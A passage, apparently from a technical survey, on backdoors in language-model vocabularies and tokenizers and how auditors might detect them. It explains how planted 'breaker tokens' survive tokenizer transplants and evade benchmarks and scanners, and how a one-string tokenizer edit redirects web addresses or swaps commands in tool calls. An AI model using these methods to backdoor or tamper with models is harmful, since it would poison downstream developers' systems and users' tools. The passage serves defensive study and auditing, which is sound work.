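The method also can't detect a row that an attacker planted before the developer downloaded the model. If the developer's data doesn't contain the trigger, the planted row barely moves during training and looks like any other unused row. In the one larger model that Jiang and colleagues tested, Llama 2 7B, a fixed-sentence trigger still worked 5% of the time after treatment, and a sentence-structure trigger worked 22% of the time. They leave open whether the method works for more advanced language models.

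## Can tampering with a vocabulary hide a backdoor?

Researchers have hidden harmful behaviour in a vocabulary in two ways. The first is to add a token that the original model almost never generates. When a developer copies that model's vocabulary into a second model, the second model generates the token constantly. The other way is to edit the file that converts token ids into text, so that users and programs receive text the model didn't generate. The experiments used newly added or ordinary tokens and did not test reserved tokens or padding rows.

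### How a vocabulary moves between models

Developers sometimes give a model another model's vocabulary. They may want to merge two models that split text differently, or to handle a language that the original tokenizer breaks into too many pieces. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), for example, describes moving a Portuguese tokenizer with 49,000 entries into three small Qwen3 models, which removed about 68% of their embedding parameters.

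The donor model supplies the vocabulary, and the base model receives it. Tokens with the same text in both vocabularies can keep the base's rows. The donor's other tokens need new rows, and copying the donor's rows would not work because the two models' hidden states use different coordinates.

*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Goddard and Fernandes Neto, 2025) introduced a way to build these rows without training, and mergekit, an open-source toolkit for combining models, includes it. For each missing token, the tool works in two steps:

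1. In the donor, it finds a few shared tokens whose rows, multiplied by suitable coefficients, add up approximately to the missing token's row.
2. In the base, it takes the rows of the same shared tokens and adds them up with the same coefficients.

If $w_j$ is the row of shared token $j$ and $\beta_j$ its coefficient, this means

$$x^{\text{donor}} \approx \sum_j \beta_j\, w_j^{\text{donor}}, \qquad x^{\text{base}} = \sum_j \beta_j\, w_j^{\text{base}}$$

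The method works because the shared tokens are arranged similarly in both models. If one model's rows and hidden states were an exact rotation of the other's, any mix would have the same logit in both. Real models match only roughly, so an attacker can look for a mix whose logits differ between the two.

### Why one mix can be quiet in one model and loud in another

The logit of a mix of rows is the same mix of the rows' logits:

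$$x^{\text{base}} \cdot h = \sum_j \beta_j\,(w_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h)$$

Suppose two toy models share the tokens "chair" and "bed", and both typically have the hidden state $(2, 0)$. The donor also has the token "sofa", whose row is halfway between the "chair" and "bed" rows, and a planted token, whose row is the "chair" row minus the "bed" row.

| Token | Mix | Donor row | Donor logit | Base row | Base logit |
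|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair | | (3, 1) | 6 | (2, 1) | 4 |
| bed | | (3, −1) | 6 | (−1, 2) | −2 |
| sofa | ½ chair + ½ bed | (3, 0) | 6 | (0.5, 1.5) | 1 |
| planted | chair − bed | (0, 2) | 0 | (3, −1) | 6 |

In the donor, "chair" and "bed" have equal logits, which cancel, so the planted token's probability is less than 0.1%. In the base, the subtracted logit is negative, which raises the planted token's logit and gives it a probability of 88%. The transplant tool works correctly, applying the same coefficients in a model where the two words' logits differ.

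In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues call such an entry a breaker token. Their attacker adds one token and its row to a donor model and publishes the model, without changing the donor's other weights, the base or the transplant tool. The attacker has to guess which base a victim will use and designs the row to line up with that model's average hidden state, so the token gets a high logit on most prompts. The transplant triggers this backdoor, which needs no special word in the prompt, unlike the backdoors in the previous section.

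### How often the token appears

Liu and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used each model as a donor for each of the others, which gives 20 ordered pairs. They sampled a response of up to 256 tokens to each of 256 prompts from three sets (general instructions, reading questions and school maths). The emission rate is the share of responses in which the planted token appeared at least once.

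In the clearest case, with Ministral-3B as donor and Qwen2-0.5B as base, the rate on maths prompts was 0.0 before the transplant and 1.0 after it. In 10 of the 20 pairs, the base reached at least 0.5 on one of the three prompt sets while the donor stayed at or below 0.05 on all three. The attack failed almost completely in four pairs, with rates below 0.02. The researchers tried rows of random numbers in two pairs, and these never appeared in the base's output, even at several times the usual length, so a breaker token is unlikely to arise by accident.

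Text can stay readable even when the emission rate is high. A token with a 1% chance at every position appears in 92% of 256-token responses, if the sampler doesn't discard it. With Gemma-2-9B as the donor and Ministral-3B as the base, the planted token appeared in about 97% of responses but made up 24% of the tokens, and the text stayed fairly coherent. With another pair, the model wrote only the planted token.

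The attack also worked in many larger models. Among 23 pairs with a large donor and a small base, the median of the pairs' highest emission rates was 0.93. A separate test used one Gemma-2-2B donor to attack 13 bases, with a different planted row for each. The average emission rate was above 0.99 in eight of the bases, while the donor's own rate never exceeded 0.03. A single donor could also carry five planted rows at once, each aimed at a different base.

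### Would benchmarks reveal it?

Tests of the donor show almost no sign of tampering. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.54 to 7.55 when it carried a planted row, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, stayed at 66%. Ministral's MMLU score didn't change either, but it was 24% on four-option questions, about what guessing would give, so the lack of change means little.

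Testing the base after the transplant is more useful. The table gives the base's accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and the highest emission rate across the three prompt sets.

| Donor → base | Emission rate in base | Original base | Normal transplant | Transplant with planted row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3B → Qwen2-0.5B | 1.00 | 50% | 41% | 2% |
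| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-3-1B | 1.00 | 44% | 42% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 64% | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Gemma-2-2B | 0.88 | 64% | 22% | 21% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Qwen3-0.6B | 0.00 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The most dramatic attack nearly destroyed the base model's ability to predict the next word, so any test of next-word prediction would expose it. In the third and fourth pairs, the transplant itself did almost all the damage, so a developer who expected some loss from the transplant would have no reason to suspect the planted row.

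Liu and colleagues also highlight six pairs in which the attack worked although a normal transplant barely harms the base. These pairs show that the attack doesn't need a transplant that has already gone wrong. However, in at least five of the six, the planted row lowered LAMBADA accuracy by a further 11 to 43 points, so they don't show that the attacked model performs well.

In the Ministral–Qwen2 pair, the planted row cut LAMBADA accuracy from 41% to 2% but left the MMLU score at 34%. A multiple-choice test like MMLU usually compares the probabilities of the listed answers, and an extra output row doesn't change their ratios. A developer who runs only multiple-choice tests could therefore miss a model that writes the planted token in every response.

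### Scanners, merging and fine-tuning

The planted rows scored in the middle of the range for ordinary tokens on a spectral test, which measures how much of a row lies outside the donor's main directions. A threshold strict enough to catch them would therefore also reject many ordinary tokens. Liu and colleagues prove a similar limit for any detector that relies on a single number, if the attacker has enough freedom to adjust that number.

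The researchers also tried the Magikarp scanner, based on Land and Bartolo's work, which flags rows that are unusually short or similar to those of unused tokens. It flagged five of the 20 planted rows as short, and none resembled the rows of unused tokens. The researchers count all 20 as evasions because shortness alone is not a sign of tampering. An auditor would still have had those five on a list to check, along with about 1% of the vocabulary.

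Merging the attacked model with a clean one had no effect. The emission rate stayed at 0.996 or higher in two model pairs with three merging methods. This is partly because the tools copy a token's row unchanged when only one model has that token. But the result also shows that the planted row still fits the hidden states after the other weights have been averaged with clean ones. A tool that dropped tokens found in only one model would remove the row.

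Fine-tuning worked better, but unevenly. The researchers trained the attacked Qwen2-0.5B with LoRA on three datasets and measured the emission rate on ten kinds of prompt, four of which appear below. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 0.98 on instructions and 1.0 on maths.

| Training data | Instructions | Medical flashcards | School maths | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
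| Programming instructions | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| School maths | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

They conclude that fine-tuning suppresses the token mainly on prompts like the training data. This fits Qwen2-0.5B better than Qwen3-0.6B, the other model they tested. In Qwen3-0.6B, training on instructions also cut the rate to 0.03 on maths and 0.07 on reading questions, though it was still 0.87 on Wikipedia text.

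The LoRA matrices were attached only to the attention and feed-forward layers, so training could not change the planted row. The model could only learn to turn its hidden states away from the row, and it apparently did so for the kinds of text it saw. Training the output rows as well might be more effective, because training strongly lowers the score of a token that is often rated likely but is never correct. In *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, their own summary of the work, Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest retraining the embeddings but say they have not tested it.

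According to the same summary, fine-tuning does not reliably remove the token "even with norm-boosting", which means making the row longer. Suppose fine-tuning has lowered the planted token's logit to 10. Multiplying the row by 1.2 raises the logit to 12, which multiplies the token's odds by $e^2$, or about 7. If the token then reappears, fine-tuning has weakened its match with the hidden state but not removed it. The token might not return without this boost, which someone would have to apply by editing the weights after fine-tuning. An attacker with that access could plant a new row instead.

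### Checks after a transplant

Liu and colleagues recommend several checks for anyone who transplants a vocabulary:

- Run the same benchmarks before and after, and treat a large drop as a reason not to deploy the model, whatever the cause.
- Count how often each token appears in responses to varied prompts before and after. A normal transplant spreads its effects over many related tokens, while a planted row makes one token, or a small group, surge.
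- Give the model an almost empty prompt and look at its most likely tokens. They should be common words, not a rare name or marker.
- Repeat the test with unrelated prompts and different sampling temperatures.
- If one token dominates, discard the donor's files and start again with a trusted donor or another transplant method.

They have not fully evaluated these checks, but counting tokens should catch any breaker token that works as it did in the experiments, because the attack consists of making the token appear often. The auditor should count token ids rather than displayed text, since the attacker chooses the token's text and could use invisible characters.

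An auditor can also check each new row's probability without generating any text. Suppose the probability exceeds a small threshold $q$ at fewer than a share $\delta$ of the positions in a set of test prompts. If real use resembles those prompts, the chance of seeing the token in a response of $T$ tokens is at most

$$1 - (1 - q)^T + \delta T$$

With $q = \delta = 0.0001$ and $T = 256$, this is about 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that $\delta$ is at most 0.0001 takes about 30,000 independent positions with no violations. The guarantee fails if an attacker aims the row at an unusual hidden state instead of the average one, because the test prompts may never produce that state.

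An attacker could also overwrite a reserved token instead of adding a new one, which would leave the vocabulary the same size. Liu and colleagues mention this but did not try it. The attack should work if the base model has no token with the same name, because the tool would then build a new row for it. The tool would not transplant a padding row, because it matches tokens by their text and a padding row has none.

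### Editing the tokenizer file

The tokenizer's table turns the user's text into ids and the model's chosen ids back into text. In the earlier example, the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.68 after "The cat sat on the". If someone edits the table so that the id for "mat" is displayed as "moon", the model still chooses the same id with the same probability, but the reader sees "The cat sat on the moon".

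In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) attacked the input side by swapping entries in the tokenizers of BERT and similar models, so that a word such as "good" reached the model as a word with the opposite meaning. The models then misjudged the sentiment of 78 to 87% of texts that contained the chosen words, while their overall performance fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points. When the task was finding names in text, swapping the names' entries worked 100% of the time, as expected, since the model never received the names.

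They also made the tokenizer insert extra words next to the trigger, which succeeded in 70 to 97% of cases. Many of these figures rest on little data. The success rates for film reviews are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests only about 32 test sentences. The mechanism is still hardly in doubt, because the inserted words change the sentence the model receives.

*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), written for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, demonstrated tampering in the output direction. The attacks targeted Phi-4, a Microsoft model that can call tools, such as a program that runs commands. Each attack changed a single string in the tokenizer file and left the weights untouched. One edit sent every web address the model wrote through another server, one replaced a harmless command with a command that deletes a file, and one added a second call to every tool call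 the model made.

Divyanshu reports no success rates and no cases of criminal use, and HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in presenting the threat as serious. But decoding is a table lookup, so the edit takes effect whenever the model produces the chosen id. Concealing the attack may take more work, since the demonstration also relied on the attacker's server instructing the model not to mention the extra tool call. Fine-tuning normally keeps the vocabulary, so models that other developers build from the tampered copy also inherit the edited table.

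An attacker could also make a padding row reachable by editing the vocabulary file to assign a string to the row's id. Typing the string would then activate the row. If the attacker had also planted a suitable input row at that id, the string would work as a backdoor trigger. No one appears to have published an experiment on this.

### What hashes and signatures catch

An auditor who inspects only the model will miss an edited tokenizer file. The weights match the original, and the logits pass the consistency check because they are correct. A log of token ids from a single response also looks normal. According to Divyanshu, security scans usually look for malicious code, leaked passwords and changes to the model itself. Encoding and then decoding a text may not reveal the edit, because the tokenizer may build the original string from smaller pieces that still decode correctly. Decoding every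 id with both the downloaded file and the publisher's original, then comparing the results, is more reliable. For Qwen3.5-9B, this takes fewer than 250,000 lookups.

Comparing hashes is simpler. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from all the bytes in a file, and changing even one character gives a different code. A digital signature adds proof of who published the file, so an attacker can't replace both the file and its hash. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizer manipulation among the risks of downloaded models and recommends both measures.

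The hash has to cover every file that affects the output. Models in the SafeTensors and ONNX formats usually come with a separate tokenizer file, so a hash of the weights alone would miss the edits to Phi-4. The GGUF format stores the vocabulary and the weights in one file, so a single hash covers both.

A hash of the tokenizer file alone is not enough either. *FragToken* (2026) describes an attack in which a contractor hired to fine-tune a model trains it to write ordinary text in more and shorter tokens. Users see much the same text, but the model costs more to run. The tokenizer file is unchanged, and comparing the weights with a published hash wouldn't help because the contractor was supposed to change them. The customer could re-encode the model's responses with the normal tokenizer and check whether the model used far more tokens than necessary.

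| Tampering | Tokenizer file | Weights | Sign of tampering in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker token added to a donor | Changed | Changed | One token surges after the transplant |
| Reserved token overwritten in a donor (untested) | Unchanged if the name stays the same | Changed | One token surges after the transplant |
| String edited in the tokenizer file | Changed | Unchanged | Text differs from what the original tokenizer gives for the same ids |
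| Text split into more tokens | Unchanged | Changed | More tokens than the same text needs |

Hashes and signatures show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest. An attacker can sign a donor that contains a breaker token, and every copy will pass the check. The transplant then creates new weights with no published hash. Repeating the transplant from verified files would produce the same weights, including the planted row, so the developer still has to test the new rows.

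## Can an auditor find misused outputs by inspecting the weights?

Published tools search for ordinary tokens that had too little training. An auditor looking for misuse would search for the opposite, because a reserved or padding row that carries a hidden function would probably look too well trained. The same measurements can serve both purposes, but no one appears to have tried them on a deliberately misused row.

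### The scan for under-trained tokens

The standard scan comes from Land and Bartolo and has three steps:

1. Decode each token to text and encode that text again. Set aside tokens that are only part of a character and tokens that text never produces.
2. Score the remaining tokens by their rows and shortlist the most suspicious 2%.
3. Ask the model to repeat each shortlisted token, and confirm those whose probability stays below 1%.

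In a model with an untied head, the score is the length of the token's input row, which stays short if the token never occurs in training. In a model with a tied head, the scan relies on the shared direction in which never-correct tokens drift. The auditor first picks a reference set $R$ of entries believed to be unused, such as padding rows, and averages their output rows. The score is each token's cosine distance from that average:

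$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} w_i, \qquad C_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert u \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 for a row that points the same way as the average, 1 for a perpendicular row and 2 for an opposite one. Suppose the reference rows are $(-0.4, 0.1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.1)$, so their average is $u = (-0.5, 0)$.

| Token | Output row | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 1.71 |
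| under-trained fragment | (−0.4, 0.3) | 0.20 |
| planted reserved token | (3, −5) | 1.51 |

The scan flags the fragment and passes the planted token, which looks about as well trained as "mat".

In some models, all the output rows share a large common component. It makes unrelated rows look similar but doesn't affect the probabilities, because it adds the same amount to every logit. Land and Bartolo tried removing it by subtracting the average row of the whole vocabulary, or by deleting the direction in which the rows vary most. Neither helped consistently. In Gemma 2B, subtracting the average raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310, while deleting the direction lowered it to 2,889. In GPT-2 Medium, neither changed the number.

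For the last step, they used three repetitive prompts, one of which describes a device that repeats its input exactly and includes many examples of it doing so. They took each token's highest probability across the three prompts. This typically confirmed 5 to 50% of the shortlist, or the 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary mentioned earlier, though Qwen1.5-32B reached 83% (2,450 of 2,966). To see what the shortlist misses, they also prompted OLMo 1.7 for all 49,575 testable tokens, which confirmed 191, compared with 175 from the shortlist alone.

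### Newer scans skip the reserved rows

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, search by the model's behaviour instead of a fixed pattern in the rows. They look for glitch tokens, which here means tokens that the model fails to repeat. Their program asks the model to repeat a token $t_0$ and measures the entropy $H$ of its prediction, which is high when the model is unsure. It then estimates the entropy for the 32 tokens with the nearest input rows:

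$$\hat H(t) = H(t_0) + \nabla H(t_0) \cdot (e_t - e_{t_0})$$

GlitchMiner tests the eight most promising tokens and continues from the one with the highest entropy. Across ten models, an average of 612 of its first 1,000 picks were glitch tokens, compared with 554 for Land and Bartolo's scan. It found more than the scan in Llama 2 7B (319 against 100) but fewer in Llama 3.1 8B (568 against 664).

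In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and two Gemma 4 models, by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one task. A model can fail to spell or count the characters of a token it knows well, so these rates don't show that under-trained tokens have become more common. Depending on the model, 15 to 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting task.

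The main aim of this work was to repair failing tokens. GlitchPatch replaces a failing token's id with other ids that spell the same text, which fixed 85.1% of the failing tokens without changing the weights. The best method that changes the model fixed 70.7%. Replacing a trigger token's id in the same way should keep a planted input row out of the model's input, but it would do nothing about a planted output row.

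These tools would miss most misuse of reserved tokens because they exclude those tokens. GlitchMiner's filter removes special tokens and any token that tokenizing text can't produce. Land and Bartolo list special tokens separately, and their scan uses padding rows as its reference. *From Where Words Come* (2026) applied the scan to three coding models and likewise used known under-trained tokens as the reference, namely CodeGemma's reserved tokens and the rows above the vocabulary in Qwen 2.5 Coder.

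A planted row in the reference set can also distort the test. If the planted row $(3, -5)$ joins the two reference rows in the toy example, the average becomes $(0.67, -1.67)$. The planted row's distance from the average is then 0.01, while the healthy rows' distances are 1.59 and 1.21. One planted row of normal length would hardly matter among hundreds, but some models have only a few padding rows. Scaling every reference row to length one before averaging reduces the distortion.

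### What the strongest directions show

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) uses singular value decomposition to audit the output head. For each of the 30 strongest directions, it lists the 20 tokens whose logits rise most when the hidden state moves in that direction. It also gives each list a coherence score, which is the average cosine similarity between the tokens' rows.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several lists contained words that Miyashita considered ethically inappropriate to publish. The lists appeared in both the base model and the chat version, so later training had not removed them. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-2-2B had no such lists. Miyashita attributes the Qwen lists to over-representation, meaning that the words appeared often enough in the training data to shape a strong direction. Under-trained tokens have the opposite cause, since they appear too rarely in the training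 data.

An auditor can't always tell these causes apart from the rows alone. Gemma-2-2B's most coherent list (0.88) consists of old English spellings with the long s, which Miyashita takes as evidence of many historical documents in the training data. But Land and Bartolo had found many long-s tokens among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma models, and under-trained rows drift together, which would also produce a coherent list. Qwen2.5-1.5B's coherent lists of Korean characters may also come from under-training, because the under-trained tokens in earlier Qwen models included Korean characters that never occur in normal text. Under-training is a less likely explanation for the unpublished lists, because their coherence was low (below 0.20).

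The published code also shows the tokens at only one end of each direction. Reversing the signs of both $v_i$ and $a_i$ leaves the output head unchanged, so which end counts as "highest" is arbitrary. An auditor should list the tokens at both ends.

Even then, the method is unlikely to reveal a single planted row. The twentieth-strongest direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B has a singular value of 14.3. A single row would need a length of about 14 to create a direction that strong by itself, roughly 15 times the length of a typical row in this model.

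Miyashita's second score is more useful for reserved tokens. It adds up the size of a token's row along every singular direction:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_k |w_t \cdot v_k|$$

This score mostly measures the row's length. In GPT-OSS-120B, the average score was 9.95, and the reserved entries at the end of the vocabulary had the lowest scores, about 0.63. A reserved entry with a score near 10 would therefore stand out.

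### Comparing unused rows with one another

*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured row lengths in four current models to estimate how often each model had seen certain tokens in training. It took the unused rows as its baseline for no exposure.

| Model | Unused rows | Median input-row length, unused | Median input-row length, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
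| Qwen3.8-27B | 243 padding | 0.2277 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 243 padding | 0.1992 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 3 padding | 0.0191 | 1.60 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 478 reserved | 0 | 0.81 |

Each vocabulary also has a token for every possible byte, including 13 bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. In all four models, exactly those 13 tokens had input rows far shorter than those of the other non-ASCII byte tokens. Row length therefore identified tokens that were almost certainly never used in training.

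The padding rows of Qwen3.8-27B also vary in length about as much as untouched random rows should. For a row of $d$ independent random values, the standard deviation of the length is about $1/\sqrt{2d}$ of the length, or 1.0% when $d$ is 5,120. The 99th percentile should then be 2.3% above the median, which matches the measured value of 0.233. A padding row 5% longer than the median would be five standard deviations above it.

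However, an auditor can't rule out tampering just because a row has a normal length. In most current models, the first layer rescales the vectors it receives, so a planted input row can be as short as its neighbours and still strongly affect that layer.

Whether an auditor can spot a misused row by its direction depends on how the software treated the unused rows. MiniCPM5-2B's 478 reserved tokens all have the same output row, so a single altered one would be obvious. Where the padding rows are random noise, comparing their directions with each other is useless, because a planted row would be nearly perpendicular to the others too. The auditor could instead compare them with ordinary rows. By chance, even the closest of 248,077 ordinary rows should have a cosine of only about 0.07 with a random row of 4,096 numbers, so a padding row with a cosine of 0.3 would need an explanation. No one appears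 to have tested this check.

### Comparing rows with the base release

If a trusted earlier version exists, the auditor can measure how far each row has moved since. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, tested this on the input rows of backdoored BERT models. Fine-tuning moves the rows of common words further, so they divided each movement by the logarithm of the word's frequency $f_i$:

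$$s_i = \frac{\lVert e_i^{\text{new}} - e_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\log \max(f_i, 20)}$$

The trigger word scored 0.4353 and all other words scored below 0.1. To repair the model, the researchers restored the 200 highest-scoring rows from the base model, mixed the other weights with the base model's, and fine-tuned briefly on clean data. On film reviews from SST-2, this cut average attack success from 100% to 17% and accuracy from 91.7% to 89.5%. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 100%.

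The comparison should be simpler for a reserved token in a model with an untied head. If the fine-tuning data never contains the token, its input row gets no gradient, and any change that weight decay doesn't explain is suspicious. Its output row may change at every step, but it should change in nearly the same way as the output rows of the other reserved tokens. No one appears to have tested either prediction on a tampered model.

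How clearly a trigger stands out also depends on which weights the attacker trained. When Jiang and colleagues trained only BERT's input embeddings on data with rare-word triggers, the triggers' rows moved almost 0.1 further than those of clean tokens. When they trained all the weights, the difference was only 0.01, because other parts of the network had learned much of the backdoor.

Chat training can also cause legitimate changes. Miyashita found that the token lists of the base and chat versions were nearly identical for Gemma-2-2B but differed substantially for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so an altered output row would be easier to notice in the Gemma model.

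### Comparing rows with the training gradient

An auditor with no earlier release to compare against could check whether ordinary training could have produced a given output row. If a token is never the correct next token, training only pushes its row away from the hidden state, as *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also notes. The row should therefore be its small starting value plus a sum of hidden states with negative coefficients.

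Take the planted row $(-6, 4)$ from the section on triggers, and suppose that the model's hidden states are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. The only way to write the row as a combination of them is

$$(-6, 4) = -4.4\,(2, 1) + 2.8\,(1, 3)$$

The positive coefficient means something pulled the row towards $(1, 3)$, the state that activates it. A cruder test that checks only whether the row points away from the average hidden state $(1.5, 2)$ would miss the tampering, because the row's dot product with that average is −1.

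This check is also untested, and it would be much harder in a real model. Optimisers rescale the gradients, and the finished model no longer produces the hidden states that determined the row's early updates. He and colleagues found that Pythia's output head reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, so the final hidden states may be a poor guide to those updates.

Intermediate checkpoints would help an auditor. He and colleagues used only the weights to trace the output rows of the full vocabulary through 32 public checkpoints of each of four models. The same data could show whether a reserved row's path through training suddenly changed, though they weren't looking for tampering.

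| Check | What researchers have tested | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the lengths of unused rows | Four current models, to measure exposure | Finding a tampered row |
| Compare rows with the base release | Input rows of trigger words in BERT | Reserved tokens and output rows |
| Compare padding rows with ordinary rows | Nothing known | The whole check |
| Compare rows with the training gradient | Nothing known | The whole check |
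| List tokens along the strongest directions | Groups of words in three models | Finding a single planted row |

### False alarms

Many reserved tokens have well-trained rows for innocent reasons. Land and Bartolo often found this with mask tokens, which mark hidden words in some training methods. The rows were probably trained because code and guides mention these tokens by name. An auditor could check which ordinary tokens have the most similar rows. If they are programming terms, that would support the innocent explanation, though an attacker could choose a row with such neighbours.

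A marker can also have a trained input row and an untrained output row, which is what a planted trigger would look like. In the model Jamba, the marker that opens a text is the only one of more than 1,500 special tokens that is trained. It appears constantly in the model's input, but the model gives it a probability of about 10⁻⁸ as an output, even when asked to repeat it.

Comparing releases produces false alarms too. Google's reassignment of marker ids between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 could make thousands of rows look suspicious. GlitchEdit, a repair method that Tang, Qi and colleagues used as a baseline, rewrites the embedding rows of glitch tokens, so a repaired model would fail the comparison for a harmless reason.

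Row length is an unreliable measure of how much training a token has had. In Qwen3.8-27B, the length of an output row has almost no correlation with the token's frequency (0.03). In Qwen3.5-9B, the input rows of the most frequent tokens are shorter than those of moderately frequent ones. In MiniCPM5-2B, the input rows of the 13 impossible bytes have lengths between 0.03 and 0.33, so they look trained compared with the reserved tokens' rows, which are all zeros. Zhang, Tong and colleagues think the bytes' rows shrank from normal starting values and that someone set the reserved rows to zero.

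### When there is no clean reference

Without a trusted earlier version, an auditor can tell from the weights that a reserved row has been trained, but not why. If the publisher planted the row during pretraining, no clean version exists for comparison. The publisher could also give all the reserved rows similar lengths and directions so that none stands out. These checks apply only to rows that should be untrained. A newly added token should have a well-trained row, so the breaker tokens of Liu and colleagues would not look out of place.

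If the original model is missing, a related one can sometimes replace it for repair. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) tested a method that uses pretrained weights to remove backdoors from fine-tuned models. After repair with the original weights, the backdoors still worked 28.8% of the time in BERT and 18.4% in the similar model RoBERTa. Another pretrained model's weights worked about as well for BERT (26.5%) but less well for RoBERTa (27.0%). Neither result shows that a substitute model could help identify a planted row.

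An attacker can also create a trigger without changing the trigger token's embedding row. Each reserved token already has a distinct input row, even if it is only random noise, and the attacker can train the other layers to respond to it. In the one published test with a reserved token, Dymkiewicz and colleagues planted the behaviour through LoRA matrices, so an auditor comparing embedding rows might have found nothing.

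If the head is untied, the auditor can disable such a trigger without finding it by giving every unneeded reserved token the same harmless input row. The other layers then no longer receive the vector they were trained to respond to. Someone who stole a model could erase its fingerprint in the same way.

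## Can the channel be caught or closed during training and use?

An auditor can usually catch a preference for one word after distillation, because that word becomes abnormally likely in the student model. Behaviour that depends on the prompt is much harder to find. Developers can easily cut off real padding outputs, but this does not affect the ordinary tokens, which carried the transfer in most language-model experiments.

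### Before training: the coverage score

Madl proposed a score, called coverage, that an auditor can compute before training the student. It compares the student's first update, $d_0$, with the change that training made to the teacher's weights, $\Delta_T$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{d_0 \cdot \Delta_T}{\lVert d_0 \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_T \rVert}$$

Coverage is the cosine of the angle between the teacher's weight change and the student's update. In the earlier two-weight example, the teacher's weights changed by $(3, -1)$. The student's update was $(1, 2)$ on one noise image, for a coverage of 0.14, and $(4, -4)$ on the other, for a coverage of 0.89. Coverage is far lower in real networks because they have so many weights. For the high-frequency noise in the digit network, a coverage of only 0.056 led to a predicted accuracy of 81.5%, close to the student's actual 82.5%.

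Madl computed coverage for 54 kinds of noise and then trained students on each. The rank correlation between coverage and accuracy was 0.95. Coverage also separated the noise that taught students to recognise more than 30% of digits from the noise that did not, with an AUROC of 0.997. This is the probability that a randomly chosen kind of noise from the first group has higher coverage than one from the second, so guessing gives 0.5. The length of the first update predicted accuracy poorly (correlation −0.36). So did the student's success in matching the auxiliary logits (−0.13), which means an auditor can't judge the risk from the training loss.

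In language models, coverage is much less useful. Madl tested it on the samples of 50 masked tokens per model, counting a token as transferred if its final probability was above 0.30. The AUROC was 0.94 for Pythia-1B but 0.49 for Qwen3.5-0.8B. At a threshold that flagged 20% of the harmless Qwen tokens, coverage missed 70% of the tokens that transferred.

Even the Pythia result is weaker than it looks, because only seven of the 50 tokens transferred and coverage doesn't measure what causes the transfer. When Madl switched to a student from a different base model, coverage fell by 0.18 but the amount of transfer hardly changed. The preference passes through output rows that are similar in both models, while coverage depends on the student's starting weights. An auditor who treated low coverage as proof of safety would have approved students that acquired the preference in full.

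Madl also tried to predict transfer from how closely a token's output row resembles its neighbours' rows. This seemed to work for hand-picked tokens, but on the fairer samples the AUROC was only 0.58 for Pythia and 0.41 for Qwen. Coverage did better at a narrower task. Given six teachers with known preferences, it correctly predicted which preference each student would acquire.

Coverage may be more useful for real padding logits than for masked words, because padding resembles the random auxiliary heads of the relocation test, where coverage predicted moderately well which heads transferred more. An auditor could compute the student's first update from the padding logits alone and compare it with the teacher's change, but nobody appears to have tried this. The comparison requires the teacher's weights from before and after its training, so a customer who can only query the teacher can't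 do it.

### After training: scanning for raised tokens

Masking hides a word from the training loss, but the finished student still gives that word a higher probability. Madl used this to find the word without knowing it in advance:

1. Train several clean students on data from teachers that have no planted preference.
2. Measure every token's probability on neutral prompts, in the clean students and in the suspect one.
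3. Find the token that is most abnormally raised in the suspect student.
4. Flag the student if this token is more abnormal than the most abnormal token in 95% of the clean students.

The last step matters because the scan tests about 50,000 tokens at once. If the auditor applied a 5% false-alarm rate to each token separately, about 2,500 harmless tokens would look suspicious.

The AUROC was 0.999 for Pythia and 0.996 for Qwen. In both models, the planted word was among the five most suspicious tokens in all 32 students, even when its probability had risen only to about 0.0003. A larger test on Pythia falsely flagged two of 30 clean students. The planted word was in the top five 80% of the time, and all the misses involved the same word.

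Clean students are important because ordinary training also raises some words. When Madl compared the chat model OLMo-2-1B-Instruct with its base model, "always" stood out from words of similar frequency by 39.5 standard deviations, probably because of normal chat training.

The scan could also cover reserved tokens and padding rows if the auditor runs it on the raw logits before software removes those entries. It would miss a planted row that responds only to an unusual prompt, just as it misses other conditional behaviour.

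### Repairing the row

Once the scan has identified a word, the auditor can remove the part of its output row that overlaps with its neighbours' rows. If the columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the neighbours' rows, the repaired row is

$$w_\tau' = w_\tau - N N^\top w_\tau$$

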